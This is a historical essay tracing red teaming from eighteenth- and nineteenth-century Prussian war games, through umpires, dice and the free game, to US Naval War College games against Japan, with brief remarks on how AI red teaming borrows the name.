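# The history of red teaming, from Prussian war games to AI testing

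## What red teaming is and how its history is usually told

Red teaming is the practice of assigning people to act as the opponent of a plan, a force or a system, so that its owner finds the weaknesses before a real opponent does. These people are called the red team, and the side that plays or defends the organisation's own position is called the blue team. Armies use red teams to test war plans, companies hire them to break into their own networks, and AI developers use them to get harmful or wrong answers from a model before the public can.

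The name covers jobs that otherwise have little in common. Zenko (2015), in *Red Team*, a survey of the practice in government and business, sorted them into simulations, vulnerability probes and alternative analyses. That is, a red team may play the enemy in a game, attack a real system with permission, or argue against its own side's plan. Cancian (2017), in a review also titled *Red Team*, pointed out that most people use the term more narrowly, for looking at a problem as an adversary would. Much of the confusion in the history arises because writers start by describing one of these jobs and end up describing another.

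### Playing the enemy in a game

A war game is a simulated conflict in which people make the decisions and an umpire or a set of rules determines the results. NATO's definition covers any simulation of a military operation, but the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) does not use it because it leaves out the players. In the handbook's own definition, the players' decisions affect events and events affect their decisions in turn. A computer that runs the same battle ten thousand times is running a model, which becomes part of a war game only when someone has to respond to it.

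The handbook's first example is a five-month game of a war between Germany and France, which Major General J. M. Grierson of the British Army ran in 1905 with himself and his staff as umpires. The Admiralty had expected to carry the army across the Channel in seven days with 42 vessels. In the game, only 22 were running by the tenth day, the crossing took 34 days, and France lost before British help could matter. The results reached Parliament, and the army reworked its mobilisation and its plans for the crossing. The handbook also counts the Entente Cordiale with France among the game's consequences, which cannot be right, since Britain and France signed it in April 1904, the year before the game. The ministry published the handbook to revive war gaming, so its claims about what games changed need especially careful checking.

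The umpire is the neutral person who controls what each side knows and rules on what happens. Suppose one player sends cavalry through a wood at night and the other has posted guns on the far side. The umpire decides whether the cavalry commander hears about the guns in time, and how many riders come back. Some umpires use tables and dice. Others rely on precedent, experience and their own judgement, as the Naval Postgraduate School, a US Navy university, says umpires did in the freer form of the Prussian game after 1870. In Cold War games the umpires were called "control". In computer security, NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, uses "white team" for the neutral group that referees. A red team in a game can show what a thinking enemy might try, but it cannot prove that an attack would work, because the outcome depends on the umpire's judgement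 or the game's rules.

In a crisis game, teams play governments and decide on diplomacy and force as a scenario unfolds. One team might play a cabinet whose tanker has just been seized by a neighbouring country, while a second team, in another room, plays the neighbour. The control team carries messages between them and announces the next morning's news. The game may involve no fighting, and much of its interest lies in how each side interprets the other.

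An opposing force is a unit trained to fight as the enemy in live exercises, which use real soldiers and terrain but simulate the killing. The US Army has one at its National Training Center. The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, cites this force as an example of a red team in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003).

### Attacking a real system with permission

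In the second job, the red team attacks the real target rather than a stand-in. *AI Red-Teaming Design*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, gives the example of a bank that hires a team to try to break into its vault. If the team gets in, the break-in itself shows that the bank has a problem, so no umpire has to judge the result.

The computer version is the penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a computer system, usually with an agreed scope. A company might pay two specialists to spend a week trying to reach its payroll database from the internet, under written limits, called rules of engagement, that forbid them to touch the factory controls. Security people often distinguish penetration testing from red teaming proper. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) write in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that a red team models a particular adversary and maps the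 weaknesses from that adversary's point of view, while penetration testers hunt for weaknesses directly. Defenders also usually know that a penetration test is coming, whereas a red team tries to arrive unannounced. Many firms still use the two terms interchangeably.

"Blue team" also has more than one meaning. In NIST's first sense, it means the people who defend a network against the mock attackers, such as the staff who watch the company's logs during that week. In the second, it means a group that inspects a customer's network and recommends fixes, often before any red team arrives.

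A successful break-in is strong evidence that a system is vulnerable, but a failed one shows only that the system held against those attackers, with the tools and time they had. This is as true of AI models as of other systems. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, describe AI red teaming as an adversarial way to surface and remedy harms from AI. They collected 228 exercises and methods called red teaming, of which 190 were automated, so the "team" is often a program. They then ran 22,500 simulated attacks, changing only the written instructions and keeping the attacking model and its method the same. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named the harm very broadly or very precisely than when they fell in between. So when a developer reports that a red team found little, that result reflects the instructions as well as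 the model.

AI red teaming belongs mostly under this second job, because the testers work on the actual model. The fit is loose because breaking into a payroll database is deliberate, whereas Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) note in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that a user can draw a hateful or biased answer out of a model without meaning to.

### Arguing against one's own side

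A devil's advocate is a person or office assigned to argue against the prevailing view. The team examines assumptions and evidence, without a game or a break-in. The Defense Science Board gives the example of a committee Donald Rumsfeld chaired in 1998 on the ballistic missile threat. Its members looked at the same data as the intelligence agencies, worked out other ways an adversary might build missiles, and came to different conclusions about the threat.

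Military headquarters have kept standing red teams. In War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, a former member of US Central Command's red team says its job in 2012 and 2013 was to find flawed logic before it became part of the command's war plans. The team did this by mapping the planners' assumptions and making them confront what might go wrong. A team like this can be right and still change nothing, because it can only offer an argument, which the commander may not like.

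The British military reserves the term "red team" for this third job. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) defines a red team as one that subjects an organisation's plans, programmes, ideas and assumptions to rigorous analysis and challenge. The ministry calls people who take on the enemy's viewpoint a "red cell", and notes that red cells are "often confused with red teams". For computer security, NIST defines a red team as a group that emulates an adversary's attack. A team could meet either of these official definitions without meeting the other.

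The Defense Science Board used a much broader definition. It included opposing forces and computer intruders, which it grouped as "surrogate adversaries", along with devil's advocates and advisory boards that offer a leader independent judgement. Its appendix of successful historical cases includes the committee of advisers that President Kennedy assembled during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, although it also describes the term, in its current use, as "relatively new". Under a definition this broad, red teaming has no clear beginning, because people have always told rulers they were wrong.

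### The usual story

Papers on AI red teaming tend to open with much the same paragraph of history. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) give the fullest version in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*. In 1812, they write, the Prussian army adopted Kriegsspiel, an umpired map game with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US military, ran simulations in which a red team stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, used red teams to assess the security of classified systems, and in the 1990s "tiger teams" of hired specialists did much the same work. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, red teams spread through government agencies and computer security. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and within a year hackers at the DEF CON conference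 red teamed language models in the largest such exercise to that date.

Others tell this history more briefly. Gillespie and colleagues say the US military coined the term for members of its own forces who play the enemy, and that it then "migrated to the field of cybersecurity". Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, trace the practice to military war gaming and say it, too, moved into cybersecurity. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) write in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* that the term "draws its lineage from" cybersecurity and military contexts.

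These papers draw on one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Feffer and colleagues took the short history in their 2024 survey from Zenko and a second author, Abbass. Gillespie and colleagues also cite Zenko. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), a paper on the mental health of red teamers, cites both of those papers for the military origins and repeats a passage from Gillespie and colleagues word for word. The story may still be true, but its five tellings may rest on the research of one or two people.

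The accounts also disagree where they should not. Majumdar and colleagues trace the "red" in "red team" to the Prussian game pieces in one paragraph and connect it with the Soviet Union in the next. They date the army's adoption of the game to 1812, but the *Wargaming Handbook* puts the origin of modern war gaming in the 1820s and the game's introduction to the army in 1824. The handbook also says that war gaming is not the "parent" of red teaming and calls the two sisters, but it is describing how the techniques work together now, not their ancestry.

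A historian's main objection to the usual accounts is that verbs such as "evolved," "migrated" and "was drawn" leave out the people who spread the practice. Somebody who had seen red teaming, or read about it, set it up somewhere else, and people who do that tend to leave traces, such as a contract, a manual, a memoir or a line on a CV.

### How to test it

Those traces are the name, people, institutions or procedure that a later practice may share with an earlier one. Two practices have a documented link if there is evidence that they share at least one of these; otherwise, they only resemble each other.

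A shared name is the easiest evidence of a historical connection to find and to overrate, since it may show only that someone had come across the term. Singh and colleagues report that practitioners who had done red teaming in other fields often object when AI developers use the term for typing prompts into a chatbot, because this leaves out the lessons of those fields. If these practitioners are right, AI developers adopted the name but not all of the method.

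People who moved between fields are a stronger link. An officer who had served in an opposing force and later ran a company's red team would carry habits from one to the other, whatever anyone called the work. Fewer people may move between computer security and AI than the usual story implies. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) cites a systematic review which found that the two communities work mostly apart, each with its own researchers and conferences. The paper nonetheless argues for treating AI red teaming as a "domain-specific evolution" of the cyber kind. That is a proposal about how to organise the work from now on, so it shouldn't be read as evidence that either field learned from the other.

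An institution can link two practices if it ran or paid for both. But many people in a large institution never meet, so the evidence also has to show a connection between the offices responsible for each practice.

A shared procedure is harder to judge as evidence of a historical link. Any two people who set out to test a lock will try to pick it, even if neither has heard of the other. The evidence is good when two procedures share an odd detail or when one manual acknowledges another. For example, NATO's handbook on "alternative analysis" does not call its method red teaming, but the UK Ministry of Defence records that NATO based the approach largely on an earlier British red teaming guide.

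*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report on how criminals and states might misuse AI, introduces red teaming as a common tool in cybersecurity and military practice and recommends it for AI. It describes a red team that attacks an organisation's systems while an optional blue team responds. The report shows that at least some people concerned with AI knowingly borrowed the idea, more than four years before ChatGPT. It does not show whether developers followed the recommendation, whether computer security had borrowed red teaming from the army, or whether the army had borrowed it from Prussia.

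The Catholic Church once appointed an official, the original devil's advocate, to argue against candidates for sainthood, and writers on red teaming often mention him. *Friendly Fire*, a Foreign Policy Research Institute review of Zenko's book, dates the office to the thirteenth century, while the publisher's description of the same book dates it to the eleventh. The office resembles a modern red team in that both have the job of finding what is wrong with a case that everyone else wants to approve. But Gillespie and colleagues, who retell the story, name nobody who took the idea from the Vatican to a military staff. The phrase "devil's advocate" comes from the Church, but it was ordinary English long before the Pentagon used it, so a planner could have picked it up without knowing its origin.

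## The Prussian war game, 1811 to 1876

German writers had been publishing war games for a generation before the Prussian game of 1812, where the usual story starts. In 1780 Johann Christian Hellwig, who lectured to young officers in the duchy of Brunswick, published a game based on chess. Its board showed terrain in squares, and the pieces moved and captured much like chessmen. Others soon tried to improve on it. In 1798 Georg Venturini, a Brunswick engineer officer, added supplies and "wounded" units, which lost most of their fighting power but stayed on the board. Johann Ferdinand Opiz, a Bohemian bank official, used dice to decide how many men were lost, in a game that his son published in 1806. Wintjes (2015), in *Europe's Earliest Kriegsspiel?*, describes all three games and finds a much older relative in a set of cards that the soldier Reinhard zu Solms printed around 1560. Players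 laid out the cards to show how an army should march or form up, but they could not play a battle because zu Solms gave no rules for moving or fighting.

Soldiers had good reasons to find the chess-like games unrealistic. A square could hold only one piece, even if it represented a square mile of country. Rivers ran straight and turned at right angles. In Hellwig's game, an attack had only one possible result, which both players knew beforehand. Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian officer who wrote *On War*, attacked such games in a draft of that book as a mechanical way of thinking about war. But Brunswick, Danish and even British officers subscribed to Hellwig's book, and Gerhard von Scharnhorst, who later led the reform of the Prussian army, recommended Venturini's game in a letter of 1801.

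The designers knew their games lacked realism, but every river, supply wagon and wounded brigade they added made the games harder to play. Schuurman (2017), in *Models of war 1770–1830*, calls this a trade-off between realism and simplicity. The Prussians argued about it until 1876.

### The father's table and the son's rules

Georg Leopold von Reisswitz lost his post after Napoleon crushed Prussia in 1806, and he later wrote that this had given him time to work on a war game. He began by modelling the ground in damp sand. The king's sons saw the model in 1811 and recommended it to their father. Reisswitz did not want to show the king a sand model, so in 1812 he delivered a cabinet with a playing surface about six feet square. Porcelain tiles with terrain painted on them in relief fitted together into different landscapes. Players used rulers and dividers to move small porcelain blocks across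 the tiles, in any direction and for any distance the rules allowed.

The royal family played the game often, but the army could not use it because the apparatus cost too much to copy and Reisswitz had not finished the rules for hand-to-hand fighting. Some papers on AI red teaming nevertheless date the army's adoption of the game to 1812, and *A Game of Contexts* (Schuurman, 2019) also says the king sponsored its introduction that year. *"Game on!" A research project on the Prussian Kriegsspiel* (Henning, 2021) puts the introduction in 1824, as does Wintjes. The later date has better support, because the king ordered sets for the regiments in 1824.

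By then the designer was Reisswitz's son, Georg Heinrich, an artillery lieutenant in Berlin. He worked for the commission that tested new weapons, so he had access to the results of firing trials, and in the evenings he tried out rules with a circle of young officers. In 1824 a Prussian prince arranged a demonstration for the senior generals. Karl von Müffling, the chief of the general staff, is supposed to have exclaimed, "This is not a game, it is a school for war!" Most histories of war gaming, including Heinemann (2024), quote him. The words come from an article that Ernst Heinrich Dannhauer, a friend of the younger Reisswitz, published fifty years later, in 1874, so they may be more polished than what Müffling said. There is less doubt that within a few weeks he had obtained a royal edict that every regiment should buy a set and play regularly in winter, as *The Prussian "Kriegsspiel"*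 (2019) reports.

Historians disagree about how much of the game the son invented. Schuurman writes that the father's version already had an umpire, the *Vertraute* or "confidant", who took written orders from teams in separate rooms and moved the pieces for them. Wintjes (2022), in *Kriegsspieler of the Month*, credits the son with both the umpire and the use of real maps, and thinks that the son called his father the inventor mostly out of reverence. Schuurman has the stronger case on the umpire, since he cites a page of the father's manual and Wintjes cites nothing. But Schuurman's citation also covers two pages of the son's 1824 manual, so some of the detail may come from there. The separate rooms are the most doubtful detail, because Wintjes associates the explicit instruction to use them with later rule books, and under the son's rules everyone gathered around one map.

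It is also unclear who introduced the dice. Schuurman credits the son, while Wintjes thinks the father took them from Opiz, whom the father named as an inspiration. So the father's game probably had an umpire and may have had dice. The son certainly replaced the tiles with a topographical map, completed the rules for combat, and produced a boxed set that a regiment could afford, at 30 thalers.

### A turn under the rules of 1824

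The younger Reisswitz recommended four to six players on each side. The umpire invented a situation, told each team which troops it had and what it should achieve, and let the players divide up the commands. The players then wrote orders, as they would have done in the field, and the umpire moved their pieces the way he thought real troops would have carried out those orders.

Each turn stood for two minutes. The map had a scale of 1:8000, on which one Prussian decimal inch represented 400 paces. The blocks had the same scale, so a battalion took up as much of a ridge on the map as it would on the ground. Suppose a player ordered a cavalry squadron to a mill 1,200 paces away. The squadron could cover 400 paces of open ground in a turn, so it would arrive after three turns, or six minutes. It would need five turns through light forest, at 250 paces a turn, and twelve up a slope, at 100 paces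 a turn.

The umpire also had to decide how the squadron's imaginary captain would interpret the order. If the player wrote "advance to the mill" and forgot that the mill stood across a stream, the horsemen might cross the bridge and end up alone on the far side. Players learned to write clearer orders because a vague one could lose a battle.

A block appeared on the map only while both sides could see the troops it represented. The umpire remembered where the other troops were. If a squadron met infantry at a mill, for example, its commander had to report to his superior in writing. The umpire could deliver the note at once, hold it for a turn or two to allow for the messenger's ride, treat it as lost, or give it to the enemy.

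The umpire used five special dice to decide the results of combat. Each face carried several numbers and symbols, and he read the one that fitted the situation. One die was for fire by ordinary infantry and for hand-to-hand fights between equal forces. Another was for skirmishers shooting from behind cover and for hand-to-hand fights at odds of three to two. The rest were for artillery in good or bad conditions and for hand-to-hand fights at odds of three or four to one. Unlike a capture in chess, an attack by a stronger force could fail, though the odds favored it.

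The dice gave losses in points. A squadron of 90 riders had 60 points, so one point stood for a rider and a half. A half-battalion of 450 infantrymen had 90 points, so one point stood for five men. A point stood for fewer riders than infantrymen because cavalry moved faster and in looser order, so the same fire would hit fewer of them.

Suppose the infantry at the mill now opens fire and the die gives ten points. The umpire keeps a loss table, a sheet of paper with a column of numbered dots for each kind of troops and a pin for each unit. He moves the squadron's pin ten dots down the cavalry column. The squadron has lost fifteen riders and fights on with 50 points. If the pin reaches the sixtieth dot, he takes the squadron off the map.

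The game treated infantry differently because a line of infantry was also an obstacle. If enemy guns inflicted 15 points on a half-battalion, it lost 75 men, a sixth of its strength, and the umpire replaced its block with a shorter one, which left a gap in the line that enemy troops could slip through. At 30 points he used a still shorter block. At 45 points he removed the unit, although 225 of its men were still standing, because troops who had lost half their number would usually have run.

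Reisswitz said he had based his figures on the firing trials, but other officers soon doubted some of the figures. An 1828 supplement reduced the effect of canister, an artillery round that scattered small balls at close range, because it had proved too powerful in the game. Wintjes leaves open whether the trials were at fault, or whether Reisswitz had miscalculated or made up some numbers. Even so, he had set a precedent, and later designers also felt they had to base their tables on real weapons.

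Only the umpire had to master the rules, and players needed to know only how to write an order. The International Kriegsspiel Society's *Rules*, a guide for today's players, still advises them not to read the rule book, in case they focus on the rules instead of the battle.

### Neglect and revival

The army moved the younger Reisswitz from Berlin to provincial Torgau in 1826, for reasons that remain unclear, and he killed himself the following year.

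Opponents of his game complained that it was bad for discipline, and its support came mainly from younger officers (Wintjes, 2024, *200 years of Kriegsspiel history*). The commander of the 24th Infantry Regiment kept its set, a royal gift, almost as reverently as the regimental flag, but the regiment stopped playing after one session ended in a drunken brawl. Schuurman writes that many other sets ended up in a cupboard because the government had issued them with little explanation of how to use them. By 1846 the game was no longer available.

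Schuurman shows the slump by counting German publications on war games, including reprints. He finds six for 1821 to 1830, one for the next ten years, two for the ten after that, and none for 1851 to 1860. The count then rises to eleven for 1861 to 1870 and thirty-one for 1871 to 1880, before dropping back to seven. Schuurman took his figures from a bibliography that the officer Constantin von Altrock published in 1908. The pattern is clear enough, but the zero is wrong, because Henning, who collected the 18 Prussian rule books known to survive from 1824 to 1903, lists one from 1855.

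That book was a second edition, which suggests that people were still buying rules for the game. The first edition, *Anleitung zur Darstellung militairischer Manöver mit dem Apparat des Kriegs-Spiels*, had come out in Berlin in 1846, the year the old set was reported missing. The players belonged to clubs in Berlin and other garrison towns. The clubs ranked one another, and in 1844 the Magdeburg club came first. In 1847 officers of the Berlin garrison played an imaginary war between Prussia and Austria, which Wintjes calls the first strategic war game in Prussia.

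Helmuth von Moltke headed the Magdeburg club, and his career is the best evidence of continuity between the game's first players and the army that later used it. *Kriegsspieler of the Month* (2022), in its entry on Dannhauer, lists Moltke among the officers associated with Reisswitz's original circle. He played the game as a lieutenant in 1828 and taught it to an Ottoman commander in Constantinople in 1837. Twenty years later he became chief of the general staff and made war games a regular part of its training.

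The wider army returned to the game around 1860, as a new government began reforming the army. Wilhelm von Tschischwitz, an infantry captain, published a version in 1862 that cut the rules from 53 pages to 21. He replaced the special dice with ordinary ones and put the results in tables. He also updated the weapons. Prussian infantry now had breech-loading rifles, which could hit targets at 900 paces in his game, compared with 400 for the muskets in Reisswitz's. Under his rules, the umpire could put the two teams in separate rooms, each with a map that showed only what that team could see.

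### Three platoons against two

Jakob Meckel, a lieutenant who had fought in the war against France in 1870 and 1871, did more than any other critic to expose the game's weaknesses. In an 1873 study, he objected that the rules restricted the umpire too much, that working out losses took too long, and that many umpires were bored or incompetent. His best argument was an example, which Schuurman retells.

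Suppose three red platoons cross an open field under fire to attack two blue platoons that are well placed behind cover, and red loses a third of its men on the way. Under the traditional rules, red arrives with the equivalent of two platoons, so the umpire rolls the dice for an even fight, which red has a good chance of winning.

The old rules accounted for deaths but not for their effect on the survivors. Anyone who had been under fire knew that men who had watched a third of their comrades fall in an open field would not arrive as two fresh platoons, and would probably not arrive at all. Meckel feared that a young officer who learned to attack under these rules would carry "a world of illusions" into his first battle.

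He traced the error to using one calculation for an entire attack, and proposed breaking the attack into steps. After each step, the umpire would consider the state of the troops, including their nerve, and choose the odds for the next roll. As red's losses mounted, the umpire could lower its chances from "medium" to "small" and then to "smallest", and the three platoons would give up somewhere in the middle of the field.

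Meckel published a full set of rules in 1875. One entry in his tables covers an infantry platoon that fires for two and a half minutes at cavalry between 400 and 500 metres away. The umpire first picks one of five columns, based on conditions such as whether the platoon is rested, whether it is itself under fire, and whether the cavalry has surprised it. In the column for the smallest effect, a roll of 1 gives 5 hits and a roll of 6 gives 20. In the column for the greatest effect, a roll of 1 gives 60 hits and a roll of 6 gives 120.

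Those numbers show how far Meckel had moved from Reisswitz. The unluckiest roll in the highest column does three times as much damage as the luckiest roll in the lowest. The die still adds some uncertainty, but the umpire has decided most of the outcome before he rolls it. The rules had become more realistic, and more of the realism came from the umpire's opinion. They had also become slower. Meckel had complained about the time calculations took, but, as Schuurman points out, he asked the umpire to do one at every step.

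### The free game

In an 1876 book, Julius von Verdy du Vernois proposed a quicker way to run the war game. He had run the general staff's intelligence section during the war with France, and he knew the staff ride, an exercise in which officers travelled over real country and directed imaginary troops across it. The officer in charge decided who had won each fight, without using dice, and gave his reasons afterwards. Verdy suggested doing the same indoors on a map.

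Verdy's game kept the two teams, the separate rooms and the hidden positions. It dropped the dice, the loss tables and nearly everything else that beginners found forbidding. The umpire needed only a staff map, a ruler and something to represent the troops, such as matches. Verdy wrote out a complete game instead of a rule book. In this game, a western force has pushed an eastern one back to Leipzig, and one of its detachments has occupied the small town of Zwenkau to the south. Early on 2 August, the commander of an eastern detachment learns of this. He has two battalions, two squadrons and a battery of guns, and he must protect his division's left flank and find out what is happening around Zwenkau. He does not know that the enemy plans to attack Leipzig at nine that morning. Verdy goes through each decision on both sides and says what the commander should have done instead.

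People called this the free game, and the versions with dice and tables the rigid game. Verdy did not claim to be very original. His own club had relaxed the rules in much the same way almost twenty years earlier, and an anonymous author in Zurich had published a free game for militia officers in 1840. A reviewer thought Verdy had described what experienced players already did. Meckel, too, had noticed players "emancipating themselves from the rules". The Hoover Institution, whose catalogue includes Verdy's book, presents it as an answer to an increasingly rigid system of charts and tables. The printed rules had become elaborate, but many players seem to have ignored them.

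Sources disagree about whether the free game then took over. Schuurman calls it a huge success and says that most later German games followed it. Henning found that dice remained central after 1875 and that very few rule books gave them up, the first in her list being a 1903 revision of Meckel's own rules. Both findings may be right. A game without rules doesn't need a rule book, and Verdy's is not among the 18 that Henning studied, so a count of rule books will miss many games that officers played his way. The two kinds of game also overlapped. According to the International Kriegsspiel Society, Verdy's umpire could set the odds and roll an ordinary die if he liked, which is similar to what Meckel's umpire did.

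The free game was quick, and an umpire could take account of mud, panic or a badly worded order without consulting a table. It suited an army that increasingly told its officers what to achieve and left them to work out how. But it left every result to one person's judgment. If the umpire was a senior officer with fixed ideas about cavalry, he would rule according to them, and a lieutenant who disagreed had no table to cite. Writers in the 1870s warned that the free game needed very good umpires, and some recommended it for the general staff and the rigid game for ordinary regiments.

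The rigid game gave that lieutenant some protection. Two umpires using the same tables and rolls would get similar results, and a critic could check the numbers against a firing trial, as officers did when they corrected Reisswitz's figures for canister. Dice could also produce an outcome that nobody had thought likely. But Meckel's platoons show that a table can be precise and consistent but still wrong, and players may believe it more readily because no person appears to have made the judgement.

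### Whether the game won Prussia's wars

Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71. Other armies, including the British and American, took up the game soon afterwards, and many people credited the game with a share in the victories. This view has some merit, because only the Prussian army had played regularly, and it won more easily than expected from its numbers or weapons. Wintjes writes that the men who led large formations in these wars had learned their trade "to a considerable degree" from the game. He thinks many officers had probably spent more time at the map than on the training ground, because the army avoided manoeuvres in winter.

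This is hard to reconcile with the record of the game's use. The senior commanders of 1866 had been junior officers in the decades when sets lay in cupboards, the old game went out of supply and hardly anyone published on the subject. Some of them, like Moltke, belonged to war game clubs, but nobody has shown that most did. The great surge in publications came after the victories, so Schuurman treats the games of the 1870s as largely a consequence of Prussia's success. But that success cannot explain the whole revival, which had begun by 1862, before any of the wars.

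Prussia also differed from its enemies in other ways. It mobilised many times more soldiers in 1870 than in 1864, and it moved them by rail, perhaps four times as fast as an army could march. It had Moltke's general staff, which trained its officers with staff rides, lectures and military history as well as games. Comparing one army that had all of these things with two that lacked most of them cannot show how much the game contributed.

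The fighting of 1870 counts against the strongest version of the claim. German infantry attacked in close columns, and French rifle fire killed them in large numbers, which suggests that the game had not taught regimental officers what modern rifles could do. Meckel later used that experience in his tables.

Schuurman makes a narrower, more plausible claim that the Prussians used war games to plan the logistics of both campaigns. Moltke's staff certainly played war games, and people can usefully rehearse on a map how to move several army corps along separate roads so that they meet on the right day. To establish the claim, a historian would need a decision in one of these wars that somebody traced to a game, but neither Schuurman nor Wintjes offers one. The nearest candidate is the Berlin garrison's game of 1847, and Wintjes says only that games of this kind "may" have influenced planning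 for the war with Austria.

A later case suggests that a war game might not help an army unless it acts on the results. Before the First World War, the German and Russian staffs each war-gamed a campaign in East Prussia much like the one that followed, and Schuurman reports that they drew similar conclusions. Only the Germans based their preparations on those conclusions. Some writers give this as one reason for the German victory at Tannenberg in 1914.

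### Two sides, but no red team

None of the Prussian games described here had a red team in the modern sense. Both teams consisted of officers from the same army who were there to learn, and the rules made both sides' troops move and fire as Prussian troops did, whatever the colour of their blocks. The umpire criticised the winners as well as the losers, and designers insisted that officers should play for instruction and not to win.

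A regimental game of 1824 or 1876 used a situation that the umpire had made up, not a real army plan that an opponent could test, and no player had to behave like an Austrian or a Frenchman. The game of 1847 came closer to red teaming, since somebody must have commanded the Austrians. It is unknown whether that player tried to fight as the Austrians would or simply fought as well as a Prussian could in their position.

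The Prussians developed methods that a red team could use: two sides with separate information, an umpire between them, and a discussion afterwards in which the players had to account for their actions. As the century went on, they also began to use games to test actual war plans. This changed the opposing player's role, because an ordinary mistake that he could learn from in a training game might, in the test of a plan, hide a weakness that a real enemy would find.

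## War games at the US Naval War College and in the fleet, 1886 to 1941

After Prussia beat France, foreign officers wanted to know how the Prussian army trained. In 1872 Captain Evelyn Baring of the Royal Artillery published an English manual based on Tschischwitz's rules. In the United States, Major William Livermore published *The American Kriegsspiel*, modelled on German staff practice, in 1879, and Lieutenant Charles Totten published a game called *Strategos* a year later. In the 1880s Livermore served at Fort Adams in Newport, Rhode Island, across the bay from the new Naval War College, which took its first eight students in 1885.

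William McCarty Little brought war gaming to the college. He had lost the sight of one eye in a gun accident, and in 1884 the navy retired him against his will at 38. He settled in Newport and helped at the college as a librarian, mapmaker and lecturer. Nicolosi, in a biographical article, thinks Livermore probably introduced him to war gaming. There is good documentary evidence of a link with Prussia. The two men became close friends, the college called its first game "The Kriegspiel", and Livermore later credited McCarty Little in print with developing the naval version in America. McCarty Little drew on other sources for naval matters. His first lecture described a game Philip Colomb had introduced into the Royal Navy in 1878, and he later translated an Italian one.

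McCarty Little began lecturing on war games in 1886 and ran his first game in 1887. That autumn the college's founder, Stephen Luce, who by then commanded a squadron, lent his ships for a mock attack on Newport, with Livermore as umpire. The Navy Department disapproved, and the college could not hold another such exercise until after 1900. It had only a few steam launches for practice, so it came to rely on games, which became part of the regular course in 1894.

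The college played naval games at three levels. In the smallest, two ships fought a duel. In the fleet game, two admirals manoeuvred their squadrons on a board once the squadrons were within sight of each other. In the strategic game, players moved fleets across a chart of an ocean for a whole campaign or war, usually without knowing where the enemy was. After the First World War, the college often used a strategic game to set the starting positions for a fleet game.

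### How a game worked

In *The Blue Sword*, a study of the college between the wars, Vlahos (1980) counted 318 recorded games from 1919 to 1941. The senior class of 1932 spent 304 of the 326 days of its course on games. Of the 136 strategic games, 127 were against Japan, code-named Orange. Of the 106 purely tactical ones, 52 were against Britain and 49 against Japan. Few officers expected to fight the British, but they treated the Royal Navy's battle fleet as the benchmark.

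Until 1934 the college belonged to the office of the Chief of Naval Operations, the head of the navy. Friedman's *Winning a Future War* (2017) treats it as the navy's laboratory as much as its school. Friedman photographed most of the surviving game records. In *Wargaming the Pacific* (2026), a recorded Hoover Institution discussion, he says that some games on Vlahos's list have disappeared, while the war planners' files near Washington contain games missing from Newport. The figure of 318 is therefore a good estimate rather than an exact total.

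In a game where Blue, the American side, has orders to relieve Manila, the Blue players first write an "estimate of the situation" covering the mission, both sides' forces, what the enemy might do and how Blue could respond. Then they issue orders. Screens separate them from the Orange players, and the rules forbid "radiator contacts", or gossip between the teams. Each side draws its ships' tracks on gridded tracing paper. The umpires combine the sheets on a master plot, and when two tracks come close enough, a contact officer tells the players what their lookouts would see.

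Once the fleets are in general contact, everyone moves to a large room with a tiled floor. The umpires remove the screens when the battle fleets sight each other. Eight inches of floor represent 2,000 yards, or about a nautical mile, and each move represents three minutes, so a fleet steaming at 20 knots advances eight inches a move. The model battleships are made of lead and are less than an inch long. Two battle lines firing at 25,000 yards are about eight feet apart. Players chalk the American tracks in blue and the opponent's in red.

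The rules measured a ship's "life" in hits from a 14-inch gun. A battleship could take 15 to 20, a cruiser three to five, and a destroyer about one. To find the damage, the umpires looked up the normal effect of the firing ship's guns and then reduced it for anything that would make their fire less effective. In an invented example, the table gives four hits. The firing ship has only three-quarters of its guns left after earlier damage, which reduces the figure to three, and smoke and a sharp turn halve its accuracy, which reduces it to one and a half. The real procedure had 45 such steps and drew on 200 pages of tables, so a move representing three minutes of battle could take an hour to play. A critique followed the game, and the staff wrote a history of the game.

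As in Prussia, the results depended on the tables, which were sometimes wrong. Friedman says Admiral William Sims, the college's president after the First World War, used game data to argue that the naval treaty of 1922 was a bad bargain, but had overestimated the power of British guns. With the right figures, the American fleet did rather better than the British. The staff also had to guess the armour of Japanese ships and did not know how good Japanese torpedoes were. They left out lucky hits, so no ship in the games could blow up as the British battlecruiser *Hood* did in 1941.

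In the Newport games, students played both sides, and each side was free to attack the other however it could. Friedman says the British and Japanese navies mostly used their games to rehearse their own side's plan and then ask what might go wrong. The Newport students playing Orange, which stood for Japan, kept attacking at night with torpedoes, as the Japanese later did. Friedman takes this to show that such attacks followed from Japan's position as the weaker fleet defending its own waters and had little to do with national character.

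Orange was much closer to a modern red team than anything in the Prussian regimental games, because its players attacked a version of a real war plan and had a real country to imitate. They knew little about that country. The estimates had an entry for "racial characteristics", which Friedman says usually meant fanatical bravery. Vlahos found cruder racial stereotypes in the college's lectures and essays.

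### What the games against Japan changed

In the early 1920s the navy planned to answer a Japanese attack on the Philippines by steaming straight to Manila, a plan that Friedman calls the "through ticket". The fleet would have to cover nearly 4,800 nautical miles from Honolulu under attack from submarines, destroyers and aircraft, with no safe dockyard at the end. Vlahos reports that in a 1923 game, Blue reached the southern Philippines with 15 capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) still active. In 1928 it had ten battleships afloat at the end, and in 1933 only seven came through undamaged. These figures measure different things, so they do not show a clear trend, but none was encouraging for a fleet that still had to fight the Japanese battle line.

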